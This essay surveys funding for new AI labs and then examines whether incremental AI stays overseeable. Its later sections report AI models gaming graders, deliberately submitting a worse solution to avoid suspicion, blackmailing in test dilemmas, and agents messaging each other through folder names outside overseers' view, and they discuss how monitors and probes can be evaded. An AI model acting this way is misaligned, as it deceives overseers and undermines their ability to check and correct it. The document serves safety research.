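In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI after what it called rare access to the lab's research. Sutskever said in the announcement, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up." The deal will give SSI about ten times as much computing power within a year. The companies did not disclose the price, but Reuters' Seetharaman reported that NVIDIA was buying $5 billion of shares and that the companies had reached the deal within weeks.

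Reports of SSI's total funding range from $7 billion to $12 billion. The best supported figure is $8 billion, made up of about $3 billion from earlier rounds and $5 billion from Nvidia. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives the total as $7 billion, while CTech implies $12 billion by saying that SSI had raised about $7 billion before Nvidia's deal.

That Globes article, from late August, also reported speculation that SSI had built a language model that updates its weights while it reads a document. A researcher in Toronto claimed that a model he had used, from an unnamed company, remembered 15 years of his writing, and one of SSI's investors expected a launch within days. But FutureSearch's survey, covering events up to mid-October, still describes SSI as a lab that deliberately releases nothing.

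SSI, which had only about 50 employees, has promised no date. Globes reported that some investors were thought to be pressing for signs of progress towards a product, which suggests that even funders who accepted a research lab without a product plan have limited patience. FutureSearch's median date for a frontier model from SSI is April 2031, the earliest of the six labs, but the forecast ranges from November 2027 to July 2039.

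Nvidia's investment is better evidence than most neolab funding because Nvidia has technical expertise and saw the research before investing. However, Nvidia also wanted a large customer for its next generation of chips, and outsiders can't tell how much the research and the chip sales each influenced its decision.

### Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines Lab, founded in February 2025 by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has released more than the other three companies. Murati says in gentic.news' *NVIDIA Bets Billions on Murati's Vision* that she wants to build "AI that people can shape and make their own". The company's first product, Tinker, lets researchers and developers refine existing language models for their own purposes. A law firm might use such a tool to train a model on its past contracts.

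The company has also released Inkling, a language model with 975 billion weights. Inkling is a mixture of experts, a design many other labs use. It uses only some of its weights for each token, so it costs less to run than its size suggests. Inkling entered the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests, in thirteenth place among about 100 models.

Thinking Machines raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before it had a product. In late 2025 it reportedly sought more money at a valuation of $50 billion, but the round did not close. Leonis Capital attributes the difference in valuations more to investors' mood than to any public change in the research.

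Nvidia has agreed to supply Thinking Machines with at least a gigawatt of computing systems, starting in early 2027. FutureSearch's median estimate for when the company will have a frontier model is January 2032, and it thinks the company could become a great business without ever having one. Thinking Machines' work so far is incremental, since both Inkling and Tinker rely on language models trained on text and then refined.

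### How much of the money backs a real departure

The four cases show that a neolab's size and independence are poor guides to how new its AI is. The table sorts seven of the best-funded neolabs with broad ambitions, using the most recent figures.

| Lab | Money raised | What it is building | Departure from current language models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | World models | Clear |
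| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | Agents that learn mainly from experience | Clear |
| Flapping Airplanes | $1.18 billion | Models that need much less data and computing | Likely, but details are scarce |
| Safe Superintelligence | $8 billion | Undisclosed; perhaps a model that learns while in use | Unknown |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | A system to automate scientific research, probably using other companies' models | Small |
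| Thinking Machines | $2 billion | Language models and tools to customise them | Small |
| Reflection AI | $4.6 billion | Language models whose weights anyone can download | Small |

These labs have raised about $19.1 billion. The two clear departures account for $2.1 billion, or 11%. Adding Flapping Airplanes raises the share to 17%, and also adding SSI raises it to 59%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on SSI, which has published nothing. If the rumours are right, SSI's model would still learn from text but would count as a departure because it keeps learning while in use.

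Some of the other labels are debatable. Radical Ventures lists Reflection under reinforcement learning, next to Ineffable, but Reflection's first release, Beam 1.0, was a downloadable language model, an ordinary kind of product. Radical places Flapping Airplanes among the labs that score whole answers against a set of constraints, while Flapping Airplanes' investors mainly emphasise learning from less data. The table also leaves out World Labs, whose world models would raise the share of clear departures.

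The four labs that might be departing from language models account for $11.3 billion in total, less than 3% of what Radical says frontier labs have raised. The two that clearly depart from them account for about 0.5%. Investors fund new kinds of AI, as expected from the argument about long shots, but they have put far more money into companies whose main products are language models.

Leonis Capital also sorts its broad group of 119 labs by how much it costs to test their ideas and how soon a success would bring in revenue. Both factors bear on whether investors will wait.

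| Cost of testing | Revenue after a success | Number of labs | Share of money | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Slow | 60 | 60% | Superintelligence labs without products, world models, humanoid robots, drug discovery |
| High | Fast | 24 | 30% | General models sold to developers, defence systems with signed contracts |
| Low | Fast | 26 | 8% | Small models, formal reasoning, generated images and video |
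| Low | Slow | 9 | 2% | AI for science, probabilistic methods, safety research |

About $57 billion has gone to projects that are both expensive and slow, so investors do not seem to fund only quick returns. But slow projects do not necessarily use new kinds of AI. A humanoid robot can take years to develop because of its motors and hands, even if a fairly standard model controls it.

Leonis argues that the expensive, slow projects suit governments and very rich individuals better than venture funds, because those funders may want the technology itself as well as a profit. The slow projects that cost less to test, including safety research, have only about $1.9 billion in funding.

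### What the headline figures leave out

Companies do not always receive the full amount of an announced investment. Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI built data centres. The companies later cut the deal substantially, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. When a funder pays in stages, the announced amount may be the most it will pay. Neither Nvidia nor SSI has disclosed whether SSI gets its $5 billion all at once.

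Computing costs also mean that this money buys less than it might seem to. FutureSearch reports that Reflection rents computers for $150 million a month, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. At that rate, Reflection's entire $4.6 billion would cover about 31 months of rent if the company had no other expenses. The same amount could fund many clinical trials at a biotechnology company, but it may pay for only a few attempts to train a leading AI model.

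When a chip maker invests in an AI lab that buys its chips, some of the money comes back to it. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) puts Nvidia's profit margin at 75%. If Nvidia buys $5 billion of a lab's shares and the lab spends $4 billion of that on Nvidia's chips, the chips cost Nvidia $1 billion to make at that margin. Nvidia has then spent a net $2 billion for $5 billion of shares.

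Nvidia can therefore accept a lower chance of success than a venture fund that pays the full $5 billion. This advantage disappears if Nvidia could have sold the same chips to another customer, because it then gives up $4 billion in sales. Circular deals make the most sense for Nvidia when it wants to create demand that would not otherwise exist, or to keep a promising lab from using a rival's chips.

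Such deals also make the two companies more financially dependent on each other. In July 2026, Nvidia was reportedly considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data centre and a separate arrangement to finance OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of chips. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% on the morning of the report. If OpenAI failed to pay, Nvidia could lose both a customer and the money it had guaranteed, and would then have less to spend on neolabs.

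Nvidia has invested in 34 of the 119 labs in Leonis's group. It also backed Flapping Airplanes, which wants to reduce the computing that AI requires, so its investments do not simply favour methods that need many chips. Nvidia may regard that stake as insurance against lower demand for chips, or it may expect cheaper AI to attract enough users to raise total demand. Alphabet develops its own models but also spread its risk by investing in SSI in 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

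Excluding Nvidia's $5 billion because of these mixed motives leaves the seven labs with $14.1 billion. The clear departures then account for 15% of the money, and the upper estimate falls from 59% to 45%.

Many investors also expect to recover some money even if the research fails, because a larger company may want the staff. Leonis Capital cites Inflection, Adept and Character, three AI start-ups that struggled to continue alone but whose teams remained valuable to big technology companies. It also cites SAP's purchase of Prior Labs as a sign that successful research attracts buyers. Meta reportedly offered to buy SSI, which refused.

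The prospect of a buyout protects investors only if the lab was valued low enough when they invested. In Leonis's example, a lab valued at $1 billion needs another $300 million before it can sell anything. If it is eventually worth $100 billion, today's investors make about 87 times their stake. A superintelligence lab valued at $32 billion that needs another $15 billion would return only about 2.5 times their stake at the same final value, and would have to reach nearly $400 billion to return ten times. Few companies could buy such a lab for more than its investors paid.

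Buyouts also affect which research continues. A company that buys a world-model lab for its staff may assign them to work on its language models. Money that investors meant for a fundamentally new system could then support incremental work.

### New methods inside frontier labs

Neolab funding doesn't include whatever frontier labs spend on new methods. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing to recent gains in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and some of these were among the most capable in the world.

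Kaplan's evidence includes a comparison of pretraining loss with overall ability. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before refinement, so lower is better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
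| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o because OpenAI gave it much more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores below o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same text-prediction loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

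OpenAI was willing to pay for the exploratory research behind this change before anyone knew how well it would work. NVIDIA credits Sutskever with leading the research behind o1 before he left to start SSI. The method improved a language model that OpenAI already had, so it counts as an incremental improvement even though its effects were large.

Most other algorithmic progress has also built on the same basis. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a huge gain to the transformer and finds that the transformer's advantage over the older design grows as models get larger. In 2022, developers also made an important correction by better balancing model size against the amount of training text. Kaplan's claim about algorithms is therefore good evidence that frontier labs do more than buy more computers, but weak evidence that they are working on a replacement for language models.

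Large companies also do some work on other designs. Google DeepMind has built a series of world models named Genie, which generate scenes that a user can move through, and in 2025 it demonstrated an experimental Gemini model that writes text by diffusion. Meta paid for LeCun's research on world models for years before he founded AMI Labs. None of the companies reports what it spends on these projects.

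OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and 2% of that would be $1 billion, about as much as AMI Labs has raised in total. If each frontier lab spent even a few per cent of its computing budget on fundamentally new systems, the companies that neolabs hope to replace could account for most of the world's spending on such systems. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that frontier labs have an advantage in testing new ideas as well as in training large models.

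The number of researchers leaving to found neolabs suggests that frontier labs neglect some of those ideas. Radical Ventures counted more than 40 neolab founders from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs in its count combined. Leonis Capital argues that researchers leave when their employer gives them less computing power than they think their idea deserves. They may also leave because investors offer them a large share of a new company, and several of the best-funded founders went on to build language models much like their former employers'.

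A neolab with a better method may not stay ahead for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by Ho and colleagues estimates that better algorithms make language models about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a tenfold efficiency advantage would last about 15 months. The estimate applies to tasks language models can already do, so it can't be used to judge how soon they could match a world model at something they do badly, such as predicting how an unfamiliar object will move.

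FutureSearch concludes from the incumbents' lead that neolab investors are betting against superintelligence. It expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any neolab can seriously compete, unless progress in language models stalls. In its median forecasts, the best-equipped of the six neolabs has about a gigawatt of computing at the end of 2028, a tenth of what OpenAI is planning. On this view, neolab investors must think that AI will transform the economy, but only after a decade or more and perhaps by a different method.

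Investors could have other reasons. A fund that owns shares in Anthropic might buy a small stake in AMI Labs as insurance, even if it thinks language models will probably keep improving. An early investor in a lab with a low valuation may need only a buyout to make money, and Nvidia can profit from selling chips. FutureSearch's argument is stronger for someone who buys into a lab valued at tens of billions of dollars and needs it to become one of the world's largest companies.

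A neolab that discovers a better design may struggle to keep it to itself. The venture firm NEA argues in *The AI Neolab Wild West* that developers of freely downloadable models have copied every major design advance of the past three years. If that continues, frontier labs will have a reason to let neolabs take the early risks and then adopt whatever works.

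## Whether incremental systems stay easier to oversee than new ones

If frontier labs copy whatever works, a new design may reach customers as an update to a model they already use. Each incremental change is small, but many of them can add up to a change of any size, and each can make a product cheaper or better while making it slightly harder to check.

Today's language models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, and developers have years of practice at correcting them. Incremental research stays alignment-friendly only if the next few rounds of improvement preserve these advantages.

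### Reasoning that people can read

A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. A hard problem takes more steps than that allows, so the model writes down intermediate results and uses them in later calculations, much as a person does in long division. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and people can read it or have another AI check it.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call monitoring a model's written reasoning a fragile opportunity for AI safety. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They argue that a monitor could catch a plan to misbehave before the model carried it out. The method works best on hard tasks, which the model can't do without writing out its reasoning. A model could still do something simple and harmful without mentioning it.

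*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which the model gained access to the correct answers without permission. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". To someone who saw only the solution, it would have looked like an honest attempt.

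Readable text makes AI systems easier to oversee only if someone reads it. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had no tool for messaging one another, so one of them created an empty folder and used its name as a message. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, according to Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it*. Anyone who listed the directory could have seen the folder names.

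Written reasoning also costs money, because the computer must run the whole model for every token, and it limits how much information the model can carry from one step to the next. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits, while an internal state of 4,000 16-bit numbers could hold up to 64,000 bits and represent several possible next steps at once. A developer could therefore carry more information between steps by feeding the internal numbers straight back into the model instead of writing out words.

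Hao and colleagues tried this in 2024 with GPT-2, a small, old model. On a test that required searching through chains of logical statements, the model got 97% of answers right, compared with 77.5% when it reasoned in text, and used less than a third as many tokens. On school mathematics problems it also used fewer tokens, but got only 34% right, compared with 43% for text.

If a later version of this method does better on most tasks, a lab that keeps its models' reasoning readable will have to charge more or sell a weaker product. Written reasoning has so far been close to an alignment windfall, since it improves answers and also lets people inspect the reasoning, but it would then become an alignment tax. Buyers who look only at the answers might not notice the loss of readable reasoning, and part of the harm would fall on people other than the lab and its buyers.

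Labs can also lose readable reasoning without changing a model's design. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that changing the rewards used in reinforcement learning could be enough. For example, if a developer penalises a model whenever its text mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. The paper proposes measuring both legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text includes the reasoning that led to the answer, which even a legible explanation can omit).

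The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI still write their reasoning in text, but the text seems to reveal less of it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In both cases the company compared a model with its own predecessors, so ordinary product improvement has already made this kind of oversight harder.

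Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training. The company has also delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Such assessments could keep models' reasoning readable, but only if Anthropic is willing to reject advances that would improve its models.

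### Reading the model's internal activity

If the written reasoning becomes less informative, developers could look inside the model instead. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards fully understanding how neural networks work. Lindsey writes that over the past year it has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The change fits the claim that labs favour near-term safety work, although the reason Lindsey gives is misbehaviour that Anthropic needs to explain now, not profit.

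One tool is a probe, a very small model trained to recognise when a larger one is representing some concept, such as cheating. Goodfire has used probes during training to reward models for solving problems in the right way as well as getting the right answer. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a test in which Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time, and Goodfire says its method sharply reduces this kind of cheating. It has tried the method only on models about 1/300 the size of frontier systems. Penalising whatever a probe detects could teach a model to cheat in ways the probe misses.

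Scaling up existing systems could help oversight in one respect, because larger models may have neurons that are easier to interpret. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, have one main function, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Researchers had thought that networks packed unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which would make them very hard to understand. Cammarata found similar results in models with trillions of weights and thinks larger models learn narrower, more recognisable neurons.

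In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi considers this an important result but doubts that it means interpretability is nearly solved. Researchers could know what most neurons respond to without knowing what millions of them will do together. A dangerous plan might also depend on the few per cent of neurons that nobody yet understands.

### How reinforcement learning changes a model

Before 2024, AI companies spent most of their computing power on training models to predict text. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) reports that when programmers ran GPT-4 in a loop on long tasks, it made small mistakes, failed to correct them and lost track of its plan. Heavier use of reinforcement learning helped produce models that could finish such tasks. The software company StackBlitz tried to build a coding product in early 2024, gave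 up because the available models wrote inaccurate code, and succeeded with the next generation of models.

The training that made agents useful also rewards cheating. The program that grades each attempt checks only the result, so a model that cheats gets as much reinforcement as one that does the work. The problem is worse with impossible tasks, because cheating is the only way to pass. If a model attempts one 1,000 times and passes 10 times by tampering with the test, training reinforces only the tampering.

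A model may learn more generally from this to work out what its grader (whatever scores its work) rewards, and do that. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about their graders. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training.

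1. They described a fictional world in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and another in which the preferences are reversed.
2. A language model turned each description into thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents covered what the grader and the leaders preferred, and left out how AI systems behave, so that o3 would have no behaviour to copy.
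3. They trained one copy of an o3 version on the first set of documents and another copy on the second set.
4. They gave both copies coding tasks in which the model had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to finish the job.

Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have recognised the statement as a test.

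| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that ignored its grader would have broken the promise equally often in both cases. The late version's honesty depended mostly on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

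The same trend appeared in style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 followed the grader's supposed preference more closely when it conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leaders, or with an invented EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other sources and left the grader out, behaviour changed much less over the run, so the training had done more than make o3 easier to influence.

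Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained to cheat shifted by 86 points.

These results come from models that had not been through safety training, so they show what reinforcement learning adds, not how the finished o3 behaved. In the early version, both sets of documents also had the side effect of reducing promise-breaking below its original level, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often.

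The result may not hold for every model either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find that the training made it noticeably more reward-seeking. Olmo may have had too little of this training or too little knowledge of how graders work.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

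Suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of training on one kind of task. A habit that works only on that task can be reinforced in every round. If the developer spreads the rounds over 100 kinds of task, each specialised habit can be reinforced in only about 10 rounds, while reward-seeking, the strategy of working out what the grader wants, can still be reinforced in all 1,000. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, enough variety likewise makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at first.

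Customers want agents that handle many kinds of work, so labs have a commercial reason to make training more varied. If the prediction is right, more varied training could change a model's character even though its basic design stays the same.

Labs have also had some success in reducing cheating since the Hugging Face attack. The security start-up Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios where they could cheat, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and above 10% for models from several other companies. Even at the lowest rate, an agent with 1,000 such opportunities would cheat about 8 times. A low score is good for customers, but a reward-seeking model could also get one by detecting that the test rewards honesty.

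### How far alignment training carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need good behaviour in training to carry over to other situations. *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), examined this using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, took the harmful option 22% of the time.

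They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this training, it fell to about 1%.

Another set of examples, in which a person faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, worked just as well with 1/28 as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why, the rate was 19%.

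In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. Because few of the stories resembled the tests, this is fairly strong evidence that incremental alignment work can improve behaviour in cases developers didn't anticipate.

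Kutasov and colleagues also describe a less successful case, in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas like those in the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in very different situations it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. A lab that wants a good test score quickly could make the same mistake and no longer be able to detect the problem.

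What a model learns from alignment training also depends on the documents it was trained on earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values. Developers can use this to guide what a model learns, but the same alignment training may also have different effects on the next model.

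Bad behaviour can also spread from one situation to another, though how far varies. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two experiments. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous advice and praising Hitler. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. The result, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated constantly on graded work but refused to help an ordinary user plan a terrorist attack. It would help plan one if the researchers told it that its answer would be graded and made the grader easy to see.

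Hacker Opus may explain how Kutasov's results fit with Lindsey's more pessimistic view that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey writes that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model could learn good principles for conversations and dilemmas, and separately learn to do whatever passes in graded work. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. The most profitable work for agents, such as programming, is a lot like graded work.

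Developers can at least check whether test results hold up in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. However, OpenAI expects more capable models to recognize artificial situations more easily.

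### New designs meant to be safer

Some researchers want to depart from today's agents because they think a different design would be easier to control. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. One part would generate theories that fit the data and estimate how probable each theory is. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would treat a sentence in its data as something somebody wrote, which may or may not be true.

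A company could use Scientist AI to check the actions of an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent acted, the checker would estimate the chance of harm:

P(harm) = the sum, over all theories, of P(theory) × P(harm if that theory is true)

Suppose three theories fit the data.

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
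| The action is routine | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| The action has minor risks | 29% | 1% | 0.29% |
| The action disables a safety system | 1% | 90% | 0.90% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **1.26%** |

If the limit is 1%, a checker that relied on the most probable theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow the action. Scientist AI would block it because of a theory that is probably false.

A real system couldn't list every theory, so it would have to approximate the sum. A capable agent might then find actions whose danger the approximation missed. Someone would also have to define harm. A customer who wanted an agent could still connect the predictor to a program that acts on its answers, much as developers build language agents from text predictors.

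Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. It launched in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, about 3% of what AMI Labs has raised. Bengio has said the checker must be at least as smart as the agent it checks, so a full version would need frontier-scale computing that only labs, governments or much larger donors could provide. LawZero planned to start from freely available AI models, which would make its first systems partly incremental.

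There could be a market for Scientist AI as a monitor for agents. Anthropic already runs a monitor that checks every action of the agents on its main internal platform, and a lab might pay for a more trustworthy one. Scientist AI would be harder to sell as a complete replacement for agents, because many customers want AI that does the work itself.

In 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a London start-up, proposed Cognitive Emulation, an approach to building AI that reasons in humanlike steps and has roughly human limits. Developers would break the system into parts and keep the poorly understood ones as small as possible. A user could then follow how the system reached a conclusion and predict what it could not do. The approach resembles Elicit's factored cognition, but Conjecture intended it as a basis for general AI.

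The Cognitive Emulation proposal was an outline without a working system to test. Its safety also depends on limiting systems to human abilities, so a company that followed it would lose any business that required more. Mathematicians and drug companies might pay a great deal for superhuman results, even from a system they couldn't understand. Cognitive Emulation could still suit customers who must justify every decision, such as courts or banks. But it would need a law or an agreement between labs to prevent rivals from selling stronger systems that people understand less well.

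### What would carry over to other new systems

Most new AI systems are not designed mainly for safety. Developers would have to oversee them with whatever present methods still worked.

| Present method | World model that plans actions | System that keeps learning in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading written reasoning | Little to read unless the system also explains its plans in words | Works for reasoning in text, but not for lessons stored in the weights |
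| Training on people's ratings | People could rate the outcomes it predicts | Works at first, but later experience could undo it |
| Training on documents about good behaviour | Little use if the system learns only from video or sensors | Works at first, but may fade |
| Testing before release | Works, mostly in simulators | Covers only the version that developers tested |
| Probes of internal activity | Researchers would have to find the relevant concepts again | Probes may become inaccurate as the weights change |
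| Checking each action | Works if developers can say which actions are dangerous | Works, and matters more because earlier tests go out of date |

These are expectations, since few such systems exist at a scale where anyone could test them.

LeCun argues that a system which plans with a world model could be easier to control than a language model. Developers would write its objectives and safety limits directly, and the system would choose only actions it predicted would satisfy them. But the objectives are hard to write well. The Lego robot that flipped a brick over also satisfied its written objective. People might also struggle to check the predictions, because the compressed descriptions LeCun favours are lists of numbers. Another model could translate them into pictures, but somebody would have to check that the translation was accurate.

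Continual learning would make flattery harder to correct. When user ratings made GPT-4o too agreeable, OpenAI could restore the previous version for everyone within days. If every customer's copy learned separately, millions of copies might become too agreeable in slightly different ways, and restoring an old version would also erase useful things they had learned. A lab could limit the damage by regularly saving versions and testing samples of them, though both would cost money.

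Some new systems may also lack the good habits that language models pick up from people. In Shapira's *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, Byrnes predicts that later, more brain-like AI will be far less friendly than Claude seems today. Byrnes attributes much of current models' friendliness to their imitation of human writing. A system like the one Ineffable Intelligence wants to build, which learns mainly from its own experience, would imitate people less. On this view, incremental systems are easier to align, but the advantage shrinks as labs add more reinforcement learning to them.

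### Using present models to align later ones

Even if oversight gets harder, current models might help people keep up. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 work on 10 common problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's rules. For each problem, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained another model with it for about 30 minutes and used the test results to improve the method.

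The best methods significantly reduced all 10 problems with little loss of general ability. They also worked on a test that Claude had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Methods developed by 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours, did less well. Giving Claude the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't improve its results.

This kind of research is cheap and improves products, so labs have good reason to pay for it. But all 10 problems already had tests for whether a fix worked. Chen and colleagues left out tasks that have no such test, such as supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors. On those tasks, a reward-seeking model might produce research that only looks convincing to the people judging it.

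Labs could try to avoid this by moving in small steps, with each generation of AI helping to align a slightly stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which Claude looked for ways to use weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones. The steps would need to be very reliable. If each step independently had a 95% chance of preserving alignment and failures couldn't be repaired, all ten steps in a series would succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If people caught and corrected most failures, the chance would be much higher.

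Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in November 2025 that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but he remained very worried about future ones. Hindustan Times reports that in 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%.

An AI helper such as Claude can also align a slightly larger language model using existing tests and training methods. For a world model trained on video, researchers would first have to decide what counts as deception or disobedience in a system that may never produce text, and then build tests for it.
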